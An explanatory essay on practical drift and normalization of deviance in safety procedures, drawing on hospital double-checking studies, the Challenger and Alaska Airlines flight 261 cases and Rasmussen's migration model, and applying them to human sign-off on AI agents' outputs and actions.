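# Practical drift and normalization of deviance: how safety procedures loosen in practice, and what this means for human sign-off on AI

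## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Practical drift and normalization of deviance are terms from the study of organizational accidents. Both describe how a safety procedure can lose its effect over months or years while the people working under it believe they are doing their jobs properly. Researchers developed the terms by studying disasters in spaceflight and military aviation. Writers on hospitals later adopted them, and some authors now apply them to artificial intelligence.

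*The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) gives an everyday example, told by a veteran nurse, from a hospital unit for newborns. Newborns need small doses, so a nurse who took a vial from the computerized medicine cabinet often had some of the drug left over. To discourage theft, the hospital required a second nurse to watch the first one discard the remainder and enter a password as witness. The nurses were busy, disliked interrupting each other, and were somewhat offended by the suspicion. So they shared their passwords and one nurse made both entries, which meant the log showed a witness even though nobody had watched the drug being discarded.

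A check can become ineffective with much less than that. Many hospitals have two nurses verify a dose before a patient receives it. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses performed the double check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behavior had influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

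### Behavior that leaves the rule, and a standard that moves

Practical drift is Scott Snook's term for "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, defined it in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The rule stays the same while behavior moves away from it, so an observer with a copy of the rule could find the gap by watching people work for a few days. The shared passwords are an example.

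Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which a group comes to accept what its own standards once marked as a danger. The standard itself changes, and this can happen while everybody follows the rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she began studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of misconduct and picked the three most controversial rule violations for close study. In the thirteenth month, she found that what she had taken for violations fully complied with NASA's rules. An ordinary compliance audit would have found nothing to report, because it compares conduct with the current standard, and the change shows up only when someone compares that standard with the one from several years ago.

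Everyday usage blurs the two terms. Banja applies "normalization of deviance" to health professionals who openly disregard rules they know, which is closer to Snook's idea than to Vaughan's. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term similarly, to describe organizations that get away with ignoring safety protocols or relaxing their standards and build that attitude into their culture. The two are easy to confuse because one process often leads to the other. A shortcut begins as a breach, and after enough repetitions new staff learn it as the normal way to do the job. But the difference matters for fixing the problem, because enforcing a rule may close a gap between rule and practice but does nothing when people already comply. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that new rules and compliance requirements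 are unlikely to be enough on their own, because normalization works through rule-following.

Neither term covers a slip, meaning a single unintended error. Banja describes an operation in which the anesthesiologist switched off the ventilator for an X-ray, a matter of seconds. His slip was that he then forgot to switch it back on, or wrongly thought he had. Nothing alerted him, because somebody had set the room's alarms to stay silent indefinitely, possibly because the staff found the beeping irritating. The patient suffered fatal brain damage. Unlike the slip, silencing the alarms is the sort of deviation that a group can get used to.

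A knowing violation for gain is different again. Researchers call the usual picture of it the "amoral calculator": a firm weighs the likely penalty against the profit and breaks the law when the profit is larger. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), notes that this model puts the cause of misconduct in the calculations of individual decision-makers. Knowledge alone does not mark the boundary, since the nurses with the shared passwords knew perfectly well that they were breaking a rule. What they lacked was any sense of trading safety for a payoff. None of them meant to steal drugs, so the precaution looked superfluous. (A nurse who did mean to steal would have found the arrangement very convenient.)

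Finally, an organization may deliberately change its policy. Someone with the authority decides that the second signature is not worth requiring, gives reasons, and rewrites the procedure. The decision may be bad, but people know who made it and when, and they can contest it. This boundary is the least firm of the three, because many small approved changes can add up to a large one without anyone considering their combined effect.

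### From Turner to Dekker

The oldest of these ideas comes from Barry Turner, a British sociologist who studied the reports of public inquiries into disasters. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he described an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that conflict with an organization's beliefs about its hazards accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. The retrospective *Barry Turner* places this period second in a sequence that starts with accepted beliefs about hazards and accepted precautions. Next, a triggering event exposes what has built up, followed by the disaster, the rescue, and a revision of the old beliefs.

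Turner gave several reasons why events in the incubation period go unnoticed. People hold rigid beliefs, focus on a smaller "decoy" problem, and are reluctant to fear the worst. Insiders dismiss complaints from outsiders, and information gets lost in complicated situations. Precautions also fall out of date, so nobody comments when they are violated. He did not count dangers that people recognized but handled badly as part of incubation. Once enough unnoticed events had accumulated, he thought, the nature of the last error hardly mattered.

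Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, asked how such a period looked to the people in it. Her explanation has three parts. First, over successive launches, engineers and managers came to share a belief that a known flaw was an acceptable risk. Second, tight budgets and schedules made compromise between cost, schedule and safety an ordinary part of the work. Third, the division of labor and the reporting lines kept information from the people who needed it without anyone hiding it, which she called structural secrecy.

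Jens Rasmussen came to the subject from control engineering, at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl came from a "systematic migration" of behavior toward accident under pressure to cut costs, not from a coincidence of independent errors. He also modeled the forces that drive this migration. Snook introduced practical drift in 2000, drawing on his study of how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994.

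Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle* (2009) looks at the problem on the scale of a single working day. ETTO stands for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, meaning that people cannot put the time and effort they use for preparing and checking into output. According to Hollnagel (2010), someone who is too thorough may run out of time to act, while someone who is too efficient may act wrongly or without preparation. He also distinguishes work-as-imagined, which is how managers and procedure writers think work happens, from work-as-done, and he credits Turner with an early discussion of that difference.

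Sidney Dekker combined these ideas under the name "drift into failure". *Drift into Failure* (2011) describes organizations with limited resources and conflicting goals, in which a succession of small everyday decisions ends in massive breakdown. Dekker has listed Vaughan's, Snook's and his own concept as versions of Turner's incubation.

The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out a weakness in this whole tradition, in a passage that *Barry Turner* reproduces. Accident investigators study systems that failed, but not systems with the same characteristics that never failed. A researcher who works backward from an accident will nearly always find loosened procedures, but might find as many in an organization that has had no accidents. The case studies are therefore good evidence of how procedures loosen, but not of how often this ends in disaster.

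### Production pressure, local rationality and coupling

Production pressure is the pull of schedules, costs and targets on people who must also keep the work safe. *Why we need new accident models* (Dekker, 2004) gives an example from aircraft maintenance. On the MD-80 airliner, a single screw and nut move the horizontal tail, and without grease the thread of the nut wears away. When Douglas launched the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, in the mid-1960s, it recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. For a busy airline, that could mean grounding each aircraft every few weeks and losing the revenue it would have earned in that time.

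At Alaska Airlines, the interval grew from 700 flight hours in 1985 to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 the limit changed from flight hours to eight months, which for this airline came to about 2,550 flight hours. In 2000 the tail mechanism of Alaska Airlines flight 261 failed, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific.

Local rationality means that an action was reasonable given what the person knew, wanted and was under pressure to do at the time. The committees that set maintenance intervals included regulators, manufacturers and operators. They worked from incomplete information, and each started from the interval then in force. Going from 1,000 hours to 1,200 on an aircraft that is flying well does not look reckless. Nobody decided to go straight from 300 hours to 2,550. Federal investigators later reported deficiencies in the airline's maintenance program and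 in its oversight. Dekker accepts that these may well be deficiencies in hindsight, and asks why nobody saw them as such beforehand. That is a fair question, but explaining why each step made sense to the people who took it leaves open whether anyone had a duty to add up the steps.

The same screw may also illustrate the difference between the two main terms. The approved greasing interval grew longer in steps that regulators accepted, which is normalization. But the screw recovered from the sea floor showed no evidence that it had been adequately greased even at the last scheduled date, so practice had also fallen short of the much looser rule. That might have been a single lapse, but it might equally have been drift, since mechanics often did the job outdoors at night, through access panels barely big enough for a hand.

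Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part of a system affects another. Loose coupling leaves slack, so people have time to notice a problem and step in, while tight coupling leaves little. Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge shows both. The people who handled truck loads, passenger numbers and sailing schedules worked in separate departments and companies, and each could change a routine without noticeably affecting the others. The effects of their changes combined on the ship, where extra load and extra passengers both reduced stability, while time pressure and the design of the berths altered how the crew docked. One person's act was then enough to start the capsizing, and there was no slack left to correct it.

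### Human sign-off on AI outputs

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. A user sets a goal, and the model chooses a step, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Ordinary software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

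A sign-off is a human approval that an organization requires before anyone uses a model's output or an agent takes an action. In software, an agent writes a change, and a developer reads the altered lines, looks at the test results and approves the change before it goes into the product. The agent may also pause to request permission, for instance before deleting files, and the user clicks yes or no. In medicine, a model marks a suspicious area on a scan or drafts a consultation note. The physician checks the mark against the images, or the note against what the patient said, makes corrections and signs, and is then responsible for the result. In publishing, an editor checks the names, figures and quotations in a machine-written draft or translation against the originals before approving it for print.

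These approvals are safety procedures in the same sense as the witness at the medicine cabinet. The organization knows that errors will occur, puts a person between the error and the harm, and keeps a record that the person was there. Recording an approval takes much less effort than checking the work, and the log entry is the same whether a developer spent an hour on a change or four seconds. Reviewers have deadlines, and skimming is locally rational for someone whose last fifty approvals caused no trouble. Coupling varies a good deal. A draft on an editor's desk can wait until morning, whereas an agent with permission to delete files acts as soon as the user clicks.

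Both processes can occur in human sign-off on AI. Practical drift occurs when company policy requires the reviewer to read every line but the reviewer skims. Normalization of deviance occurs when the team comes to regard skimming as what a review is, and perhaps rewrites the policy to match. Either can lead to nominal review, which people still perform and record but which no longer changes outcomes or catches errors at a useful rate.

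So far, writers who apply these ideas to AI have mostly argued from analogy. Barkett and colleagues compare the companies that develop AI with the organizations behind Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They acknowledge that such cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure. Willison, commenting on an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writes about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. He wonders whether anyone will care about the danger before it causes a loss large enough to make headlines. The catch rate, the share of real errors or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops, is more direct evidence about human sign-off. An approval log does not contain it. To measure it, someone has to know which outputs were wrong and count how many the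 reviewer let through.

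## Why work departs from written procedures

People who care about safety also skip safety steps, though managers often blame carelessness. The Government of Alberta's *When Good Workers Ignore the Rules* reports that most of the workers studied were strongly motivated to avoid harming themselves and others, yet intentionally departed from safety procedures very regularly. The procedures themselves are part of the reason, and so is the limited time people have for any task.

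### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

French-language ergonomists distinguished *le travail prescrit*, the work that procedures prescribe, from *le travail réalisé*, the work people actually do. Steven Shorrock, a human factors psychologist, recalls in an article quoted in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) that early ergonomists realized they had to study both. Hollnagel's terms work-as-imagined and work-as-done come from this tradition. Work-as-imagined is broader than the written rule because it includes any idea people have of how others do their jobs, and even how they plan their own. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, stress that comparing the two does not require treating either as correct. If a nurse departs from a policy, either the nurse or the policy may be wrong.

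Shorrock adds two varieties. Work-as-prescribed is what the procedures state, which may differ from what managers imagine. Work-as-disclosed is what people say or write about work. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) gives several reasons why it differs from work-as-done. People may not know the work well, may find the technical details hard to explain, or may fear the consequences of being frank. Approval logs and answers to auditors are both work-as-disclosed.

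Even close colleagues can be wrong about how the others work. Hounsgaard (2018), in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, describes a Danish spine center where six physicians sorted incoming referrals. The procedure had two categories, "urgent" and "normal". In practice the physicians also wrote "urgent +", "urgent ++" and "urgent +++", or walked over to the secretary to say that a case really was urgent. They had never discussed this, and each believed that the other five kept to the two categories.

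Some procedures leave out what people need to know to follow them. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* covers 16 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. One trust's policy required a second signature for infusions. The people who wrote it meant the signature to confirm that the right patient was getting the right drug at the correct pump settings. Nurses in a focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe, so a nurse could sign in good faith without looking at the pump.

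Procedures also pile up and conflict. Hollnagel cites a count of about 75 guidelines and policies that apply to one emergency operation for a broken hip. He also describes ground crews who push aircraft back from the gate for many airlines. Each airline has its own procedure, and the crews tend to settle on a general version. In one incident, the tug driver saw a thumbs-up and applied power while the pilots were still waiting for the ground crew to tell them to release the parking brakes. When the aircraft resisted, the driver applied more power, and the nose gear collapsed.

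Two rules can also require the same person to do two things at once. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, which exploded in 1988, maintenance supervisors were supposed to meet the production operators at the end of a shift and go through the permits for unfinished jobs. But the operators were busy then, handing over to the next shift. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the supervisors therefore signed the permits and left them on a desk.

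### How often people follow procedures

Hospitals offer some of the best counts of how often staff follow procedures, because researchers can watch the work and compare each step with the policy. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* summarizes observations that Alsulami and colleagues made at a British children's hospital from April to July 2012. Policy there required a second nurse to check every medicine during preparation and administration. The researchers divided the process into 15 steps, and nurses followed the policy more than 90% of the time for 11 of them. But both nurses worked out the dose independently in only 30% of cases. Nurses double-checked the labels on syringes used for flushing a line in 67% of cases, the speed of an injection into a vein in 71%, and the giving of the medicine in 83%. An average over all 15 steps would have looked fairly high and hidden how rarely both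 nurses calculated the dose independently.

Alsulami and colleagues also surveyed 48 nurses that summer about what stood in the way of double-checking. About 85% agreed that interruptions were an obstacle, 83% pointed to staff shortages and workload, and 65% said a second nurse was often unavailable. These answers are work-as-disclosed, and a nurse may find it easier to blame interruptions than to say the check seems pointless. The observations are also imperfect, because nurses may check more carefully when they know someone is watching.

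In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's units, one nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Some of her colleagues also thought the second check was unnecessary for familiar medicines and patients. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* also covers interviews with 77 Dutch nurses, which suggest that nurses judge the risk informally, asking for a second check when the drug is dangerous or the calculation is hard and skipping it when they know the drug well.

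The evidence from aircraft maintenance is thinner but similar. Australia's air safety investigators sent a questionnaire to 4,600 maintenance workers in September 1998 and received 1,359 replies. Hobbs and Williamson (2000) found that procedural shortcuts, misunderstandings and memory lapses were the most frequent unsafe acts reported. The response rate was 29%, so the people who replied may not be typical.

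*Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) lists several main reasons for violations at work: the expectation that people will have to bend the rules to get the job done, workers' confidence that they are skilled enough to do without the rules, opportunities for shortcuts, and poor planning.

### The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off

Hollnagel's 2009 book traces these reasons to a single principle, the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. Being thorough means going ahead with an activity only when one is confident that the conditions for success are in place and that it will have no unwanted effects. Being efficient means using no more time, money, materials or effort than an acceptable result requires. Every activity needs at least a little of both to succeed.

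People usually make this trade-off by rules of thumb rather than by calculation. Hounsgaard reproduces 17 of these rules from Hollnagel's work. Some are judgments about the object at hand, such as "it looks fine" or "it is good enough for now". Others are based on experience ("it normally works") or time pressure ("it must be ready in time"). Several concern other people: someone else has checked it already, someone else will check it later, or "if you don't say anything, I won't either".

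Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) gives a good example of an "it looks fine" check. Nurses on one ward spoke of the "goldfish check", in which a nurse held up a bag of saline and a colleague confirmed it from a distance. From there, the colleague could establish only that the bag had no goldfish in it. The check still served some purpose, because it spared the colleague from interrupting their own work to come over and read the label.

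Organizations take shortcuts too, and Hollnagel lists five. The first is negative reporting, in which staff report only what goes wrong. This saves time, but it makes an uneventful week look the same as a week in which nobody checked. An organization may also reduce redundancy, such as by removing a second inspector who seldom finds anything. The third and fourth, meeting production targets and cutting unnecessary costs, are ordinary management goals that become shortcuts when they take time or money away from preparation. The fifth is the double bind, in which the official policy puts safety first but staff learn that the schedule takes priority whenever the two conflict.

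In a passage of the book that appears in mamund's online reading notes (2014), Hollnagel argues that managers' trade-offs are at least as important as those on the front line. Managers are usually far from the work in both time and distance, and their information about it is scattered, whereas a mechanic who skips a step knows which step it was.

### A 30-minute check in a 20-minute slot

Suppose a factory has a standby pump that starts only if the main pump fails. A technician services it once a month, following a procedure that takes 30 minutes, but the production planner has left only 20 minutes for the work.

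| Step | Minutes in the procedure | Minutes spent | The technician's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current version of the procedure | 3 | 0 | I did this job last month. |
| Cut the power and lock the switch | 5 | 5 | If the pump starts now, I could lose a hand. |
| Inspect the seals and coupling | 6 | 6 | This is what I came to do. |
| Grease the bearings | 4 | 4 | The pump will fail without it. |
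| Refit the guard with a torque wrench from the tool store | 5 | 3 | I can feel when a bolt is tight. |
| Run the pump and watch for heat and leaks | 5 | 1 | It sounds normal, and the night shift runs it every week. |
| Have a colleague inspect the job and sign | 2 | 1 | He knows my work. |
| Total | 30 | 20 | |

The technician first skips reading the procedure, because he remembers it and the pump will look the same either way. He then tightens the bolts by hand, which saves a walk to the tool store, and the bolts have never come loose. He still needs to save five more minutes, so he takes most of them from the test run. He reasons that a pump that is going to fail at once will do so in the first minute, and that the night shift will presumably notice any slower failure. The colleague glances at the pump, sees that it looks tidy, and signs.

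The technician keeps the steps that protect his own hands and those that count as the job itself. Nearly all the steps he drops are verification. If he kept them and overran by ten minutes, production would stop and somebody would ask why, but nobody is likely to ask about a shorter test run.

Suppose the manufacturer has changed the grease because the old type breaks down in a new model of bearing. He would have learned this from the current version of the procedure. Failing that, the bearing would have become hot in the fourth minute of the test run, or a colleague with time to inspect the job might have asked which grease he had used. Each omission was reasonable assuming the other checks were still in place. The record shows a complete service done in 20 minutes, and the planner may well take this as proof that 20 minutes is enough.

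### When each check relies on another

The same thing can happen across several workplaces. Hounsgaard follows a CT scan through three of them. The general practitioner was supposed to read the full report but read only the headings, to save time for other patients. He expected the headings to include every finding that needed action. The hospital staff, following their own agreed procedure, put only the main finding about suspected cancer in the heading and left incidental findings to the text below. The physicians at the spine center were also supposed to assess the scan, but they normally looked only at the referral letter and the patient's age because they had a target of dealing with all referrals the same day. Another reason was that the hospital and the general practitioner had already checked the scan.

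An incidental finding could therefore pass through all three places without anyone acting on it. Each party could say that the other two should have acted, and the hospital had broken no rule. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review of Hollnagel's book, recounts a case with a worse outcome. Several physicians treating an accident victim concentrated on the head injury, each assuming that another was dealing with the rest. They all missed a dislocated hip, which lost its blood supply and eventually needed replacing.

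In principle, a second check should help a great deal. If two checkers work separately and each misses a third of errors, together they should miss a ninth. This holds only if their misses are unrelated and neither checker relaxes because the other is there.

A randomized trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), measured how much a second check helps. The researchers put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, two at a time, through 41 simulated medication rounds with errors planted among the doses. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors. If a second nurse were equally accurate and her misses were unrelated to the first nurse's, the two would catch about 89%. The pairs caught 77.7%, and they took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Part of the shortfall probably comes from errors that are hard for anyone to spot.

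Some of it, however, came from reduced effort. The researchers compared each nurse's error detection when working alone and when acting as the first of two checkers. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, detection was 26% higher when they worked alone. The second check brought this group no significant gain, with pairs catching 67% of errors and single nurses 73%. Among more experienced nurses, it raised detection from 63.2% to 82.5%. A second checker can therefore help considerably, but the benefit depends on the checkers' experience and on whether the first one keeps up their effort.

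### Work-to-rule

In a work-to-rule, employees protest by following every written rule exactly. They keep working and do nothing the employer can easily punish, but output falls. In a comment on the University of Portsmouth's *Do as I say, not as I do*, the historian Mike Esbester notes that British railway companies were worried when workers threatened to do this.

The University of Portsmouth's *Rule breaking and its consequences* describes how a railway dismissed an engine cleaner after an accident in 1911 for moving a locomotive without being qualified. Cleaners commonly moved locomotives while learning the trade. The article argues that their superiors no doubt knew about this and tolerated it because it kept the trains running cheaply. The company applied the rule only after something had gone wrong. Hollnagel objects to this kind of judgment in general. He argues that employers expect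 people to be efficient and thorough at the same time, or rather to have been thorough whenever efficiency later turns out to have been a mistake.

Hollnagel's figures for air traffic control near Frankfurt show how little spare time controllers can have. A controller's standard instruction to an arriving aircraft takes about 4.7 seconds, and the clipped version that controllers use takes about 3.0. At busy times there are 50 arrivals an hour with about 14 transmissions each, or 700 in all. If every transmission were as long as the standard example, controllers' transmissions would fill almost 55 minutes of each hour, not counting pilots' readbacks. At the length of the clipped version, they would fill 35 minutes. Hollnagel's own, more cautious estimate is that saving one second per transmission frees about 11 minutes an hour.

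In another passage that mamund quotes, Hollnagel concludes that if everybody tried to be thorough, productivity would collapse and safety would not necessarily improve. The claim about productivity is convincing, though a work-to-rule somewhat exaggerates how much compliance slows work, since people who want to cause delay will choose the slowest reading of every rule. The claim about safety needs other evidence, because a work-to-rule shows that an organization depends on departures from its procedures but not which of those departures are safe.

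### Does the principle predict anything?

Hollnagel said in a 2008 lecture, as reported in Namahn's *Erik Hollnagel*, that the trade-off applies to any situation or domain, and he suggests in his book that any living system with a little self-awareness will show it. Such breadth is a problem for a theory. A nurse who checks a dose has favored thoroughness and one who skips the check has favored efficiency, so no observation of a nurse could count against the principle.

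Findings on electronic records show the difficulty. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports one study in which nurses double-checked less often with electronic medication charts than with paper ones, and another in which nurses said that electronic records and barcodes made double-checking easier. The principle fits both findings, since a nurse may feel that the computer has already done the checking, or may use the time it saves to check more.

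Patient Safety Solutions calls the principle "a great concept looking for a useful application". In its review, the organization says the principle would be most useful in designing new processes, where it could help people foresee which shortcuts staff will take, and that Hollnagel seems to agree. He discusses using the principle in methods that estimate risks in advance, such as probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood of different chains of failure.

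Hollnagel holds that failures come from the same adjustments that produce successes, so a trade-off is never wrong in itself. He does not offer his account as a way to pick out the shortcut that will cause the next accident, and he thinks no method could do that by looking for bad shortcuts. An analyst can, however, find the places where a shortcut would matter most. In a passage that mamund quotes, Hollnagel recommends insisting on thoroughness where work passes from one part of a system to another, if that transition is critical to both safety and output. The CT scan went astray at transitions of this kind.

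This is a reasonable answer, but it means that testable predictions must come from the particular rules of thumb, not the general principle. If people reason that someone else will check later, a first checker should do worse when a second one follows. The trial with 82 nurses tested this and found a clear effect among the less experienced. If people save effort where they see little risk, they should double-check dangerous drugs more consistently than familiar ones. Nurses report doing so, but many ward managers could have predicted that without Hollnagel's principle. The principle doesn't specify how much thoroughness people give up for a given gain in efficiency, so a planner can't use it to work out whether a 25-minute slot would have saved the test run. It also doesn't explain by itself why people give up thoroughness more often than efficiency, because that depends on the pressures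 around them.

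## How small savings move an organization toward the limit of safe operation

Rasmussen's migration model explains why people's trade-offs tend to add up in one direction. If people skipped a check one day and took extra care the next, their trade-offs might cancel out over the years.

### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen starts from the fact that any job leaves people some freedom in how they do it. A ferry company with a timetable to keep can still vary the size of the crew, the time in port and the number of checks before departure. Each combination is a point in a space of possible ways of working, and three boundaries enclose the part of that space where the company can operate. Beyond the first, the company loses too much money to survive; beyond the second, the workload is more than the crew can or will accept; and beyond the third, people can lose control of the hazard.

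Two pressures act inside this space, and Rasmussen calls them gradients because they work like slopes. Managers supply a cost gradient by pressing for savings. Workers find an effort gradient as they learn which ways of doing the job are less tiring. Moving away from the boundaries of cost and workload generally means moving toward the boundary of safety, even though neither group wants to get closer to an accident.

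Working conditions change from day to day, so people keep adjusting how they work. Rasmussen compares these adjustments to Brownian motion, the random movement of molecules in a gas. They have no overall direction on their own, but the two gradients, toward lower cost and less effort, are likely to move them systematically toward the safety boundary. People who cross the boundary learn where it is if they can recover, but if they can't, there may be an accident.

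Rasmussen's diagram also includes a counter-pressure from safety campaigns, which lasts only as long as somebody keeps it up. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a 2021 post on the blog Surfing Complexity, cautions against reading the diagram as a single point for the whole system's state. Rasmussen was describing people who move about in a work space. Later versions do use a single "operating point" for a whole organization, as in *Going Solid*, a 2005 paper on hospitals by Richard Cook and Rasmussen. A single point is convenient for modeling, but it can't show departments moving separately.

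### Why layered defenses hide the approach

Hazardous plants have several layers of protection so that no single fault causes an accident, but this also means that a single fault often has no visible effect. Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, contrasts this with driving through Paris at rush hour, which people survive because they see their mistakes at once and correct them. A technician who leaves a standby pump disconnected sees nothing unusual as long as the main pump runs.

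Rasmussen therefore thought that finding hidden faults sooner would improve safety more than making them rarer. Suppose a plant has three independent defenses, and each fails once a year. If staff find and repair every failure within a day, all three will be down at once on about one day in 49 million. If each failure goes unnoticed for three months, that rises to one day in 64, even though the defenses fail just as often.

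How far one person can safely go also depends on which defenses other people have already weakened, and that person usually hasn't been told. Rasmussen concluded that layered defenses are likely to degenerate systematically over time when cost pressure dominates. Eventually a normal variation in somebody's work can set off an accident, and Rasmussen, like Turner, thought it hardly mattered which variation did so.

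Risk management departments have a similar problem. When they succeed, they have no visible results, so they are an obvious target for budget cuts when money is short.

### A random walk with a bias

Rasmussen presented the model as a diagram, without equations, but a one-dimensional version is easy to write down. Put economic failure at one end of a line, the safety limit at the other, and a company halfway between. Each change in working practice moves the company one step of fixed size. With probability *p* the step goes toward the safety limit, and with probability *q* = 1 − *p* it goes toward economic failure. If each end is *n* steps away, the probability that the company reaches the safety limit first is

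*P* = 1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)ⁿ)

The table gives this probability for three step sizes and three levels of bias.

| Step size, as a share of the distance to the limit | 45% of steps go toward the limit | 50% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 50% | 98% |
| 2.5% | 0.03% | 50% | 99.97% |

Without a bias, step size makes no difference to where the company ends up. With 55 changes in every 100 going toward the limit, smaller steps make the company more likely to end up there, because random variation averages out over more changes and the bias determines the result. But smaller steps take longer. With the 55% bias, the company reaches one end or the other after 76 changes on average if each covers a tenth of the distance, and after about 400 if each covers a fortieth. Allowing only small changes therefore gives a manager more time, which helps if somebody uses it to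 find out how close the company is to the limit.

The calculation assumes the odds never change. In practice, a company close to bankruptcy will probably cut costs harder, and one that has just had a scare may become more careful.

### Simulating the model

In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears (2017) built a model in which the pressures change in response to events. They used system dynamics, which represents a system as quantities that affect one another and calculates how those quantities change over time.

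*Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which an organization's operating point moves along a vertical axis, where higher means safer. Cost and workload form a single boundary. Near the bottom is the true safety boundary, whose location nobody in the organization knows. Above it is a "marginal" boundary, the organization's own estimate of how low the operating point can go while leaving some room for error.

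Ordinary variation in the work sometimes takes operations below the marginal boundary without an accident. People become alarmed and move operations back up, but they have also learned that the lower position was survivable. The marginal boundary therefore settles lower, and the next approach causes less alarm. Expectations about efficiency also shift, because a period of cheaper operation without an accident becomes the new target. Both loops reinforce themselves, so the bias can grow as the company drifts, whereas in the random walk it stays constant.

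Morrison and Wears ran the model under various scenarios, and it reproduced the behavior Rasmussen had described. Organizations could end up "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of a catastrophic failure.

Nizar and colleagues extended the model to shipping, where managers work ashore and see little of what happens on board. Some companies save money by sailing without a third mate. The remaining officers have more work and less rest, so they look for shortcuts, which they often do not report to the office. In one scenario, the simulated managers knew about only some of these shortcuts, while in the other they knew about all of them and took them into account when balancing safety against efficiency.

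The researchers ran each scenario 100 times. Over 15 simulated years, companies with poorly informed managers had an average of 13.1 accidents, compared with 7.8 for those with well-informed managers, a 41% reduction. In one-year runs, the reduction was 35%. Better information slowed the drift but didn't end it. These results show that, in a system with this structure, managers can prevent many accidents by learning how people actually work, even if commercial pressure stays the same. The percentages are not forecasts for real fleets, because the model's quantities have no units and its settings come from theory and assumption.

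### Alaska Airlines flight 261

Dekker uses the loss of Alaska Airlines flight 261 on January 31, 2000, as his main example of drift into failure. All 88 people on board died, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's page *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*.

Two routine tasks protected the screw and nut in the aircraft's tail. Mechanics greased them and, at longer intervals, measured "end play", the looseness between screw and nut, which indicates how much of the thread has worn away. The measurement was the backup for the greasing, and the airline extended the intervals for both. The figures below come from *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air crashes.

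| Year | Greasing interval | End play interval | Approval and grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 flight hours | 5,000 flight hours | The FAA approved the airline's maintenance program |
| 1987 | 500 hours | 5,000 hours | The airline moved greasing from every second "B check", a periodic service, to every one |
| 1988 | 1,000 hours | 26 months (about 6,400 hours) | FAA approval, grounds unknown |
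| 1991 | 1,200 hours | 26 months | FAA approval, grounds unknown |
| 1994 | 1,600 hours | 26 months | FAA approval, grounds unknown |
| 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550 hours) | 30 months (about 9,550 hours) | FAA approval, citing the manufacturer's new greasing interval and the records of five aircraft |

Dekker's account differs from these records in several places. He says the greasing interval rose to 1,000 hours in 1987, but the airline shortened it to 500 that year. He measures the total drift from the 300 hours in an early Douglas document, but the manufacturer's maintenance planning documents recommended 600 to 900. The final interval was three to four times that recommended length, rather than more than eight times. He also says the end play interval started at 2,500 hours, but the airline's approved program started at 5,000.

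The drift was still large, since the greasing interval grew fivefold between 1987 and 1996. But it was less gradual than Dekker suggests. The interval doubled in a single step in 1988, when the airline abolished B checks and moved their tasks elsewhere.

The 1996 approvals show how several organizations can take part in a decision without any of them examining it. The FAA's inspector for the airline accepted the longer greasing interval because the manufacturer now recommended 3,600 hours or 15 months, whichever came first. That recommendation came from an industry review that moved a whole package of tasks to a longer interval without analyzing each one. The reviewers did not consider the earlier interval of 600 to 900 hours, and nobody consulted the manufacturer's design engineers, who did not know about the change.

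Alaska Airlines supported the longer interval between end play checks with maintenance records from five aircraft in a fleet of just over 40. It identified two other tasks that needed shorter intervals but did not consider the end play check separately. The manufacturer recommended a check every 30 months or about 7,200 flight hours, whichever came first. Alaska kept the 30-month limit but was the only US airline to drop the hour limit. Its aircraft were flying more each month, so 30 months had come to amount to about 9,550 flight hours. Under the hour limit, flight 261's aircraft would have been due for a check at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash.

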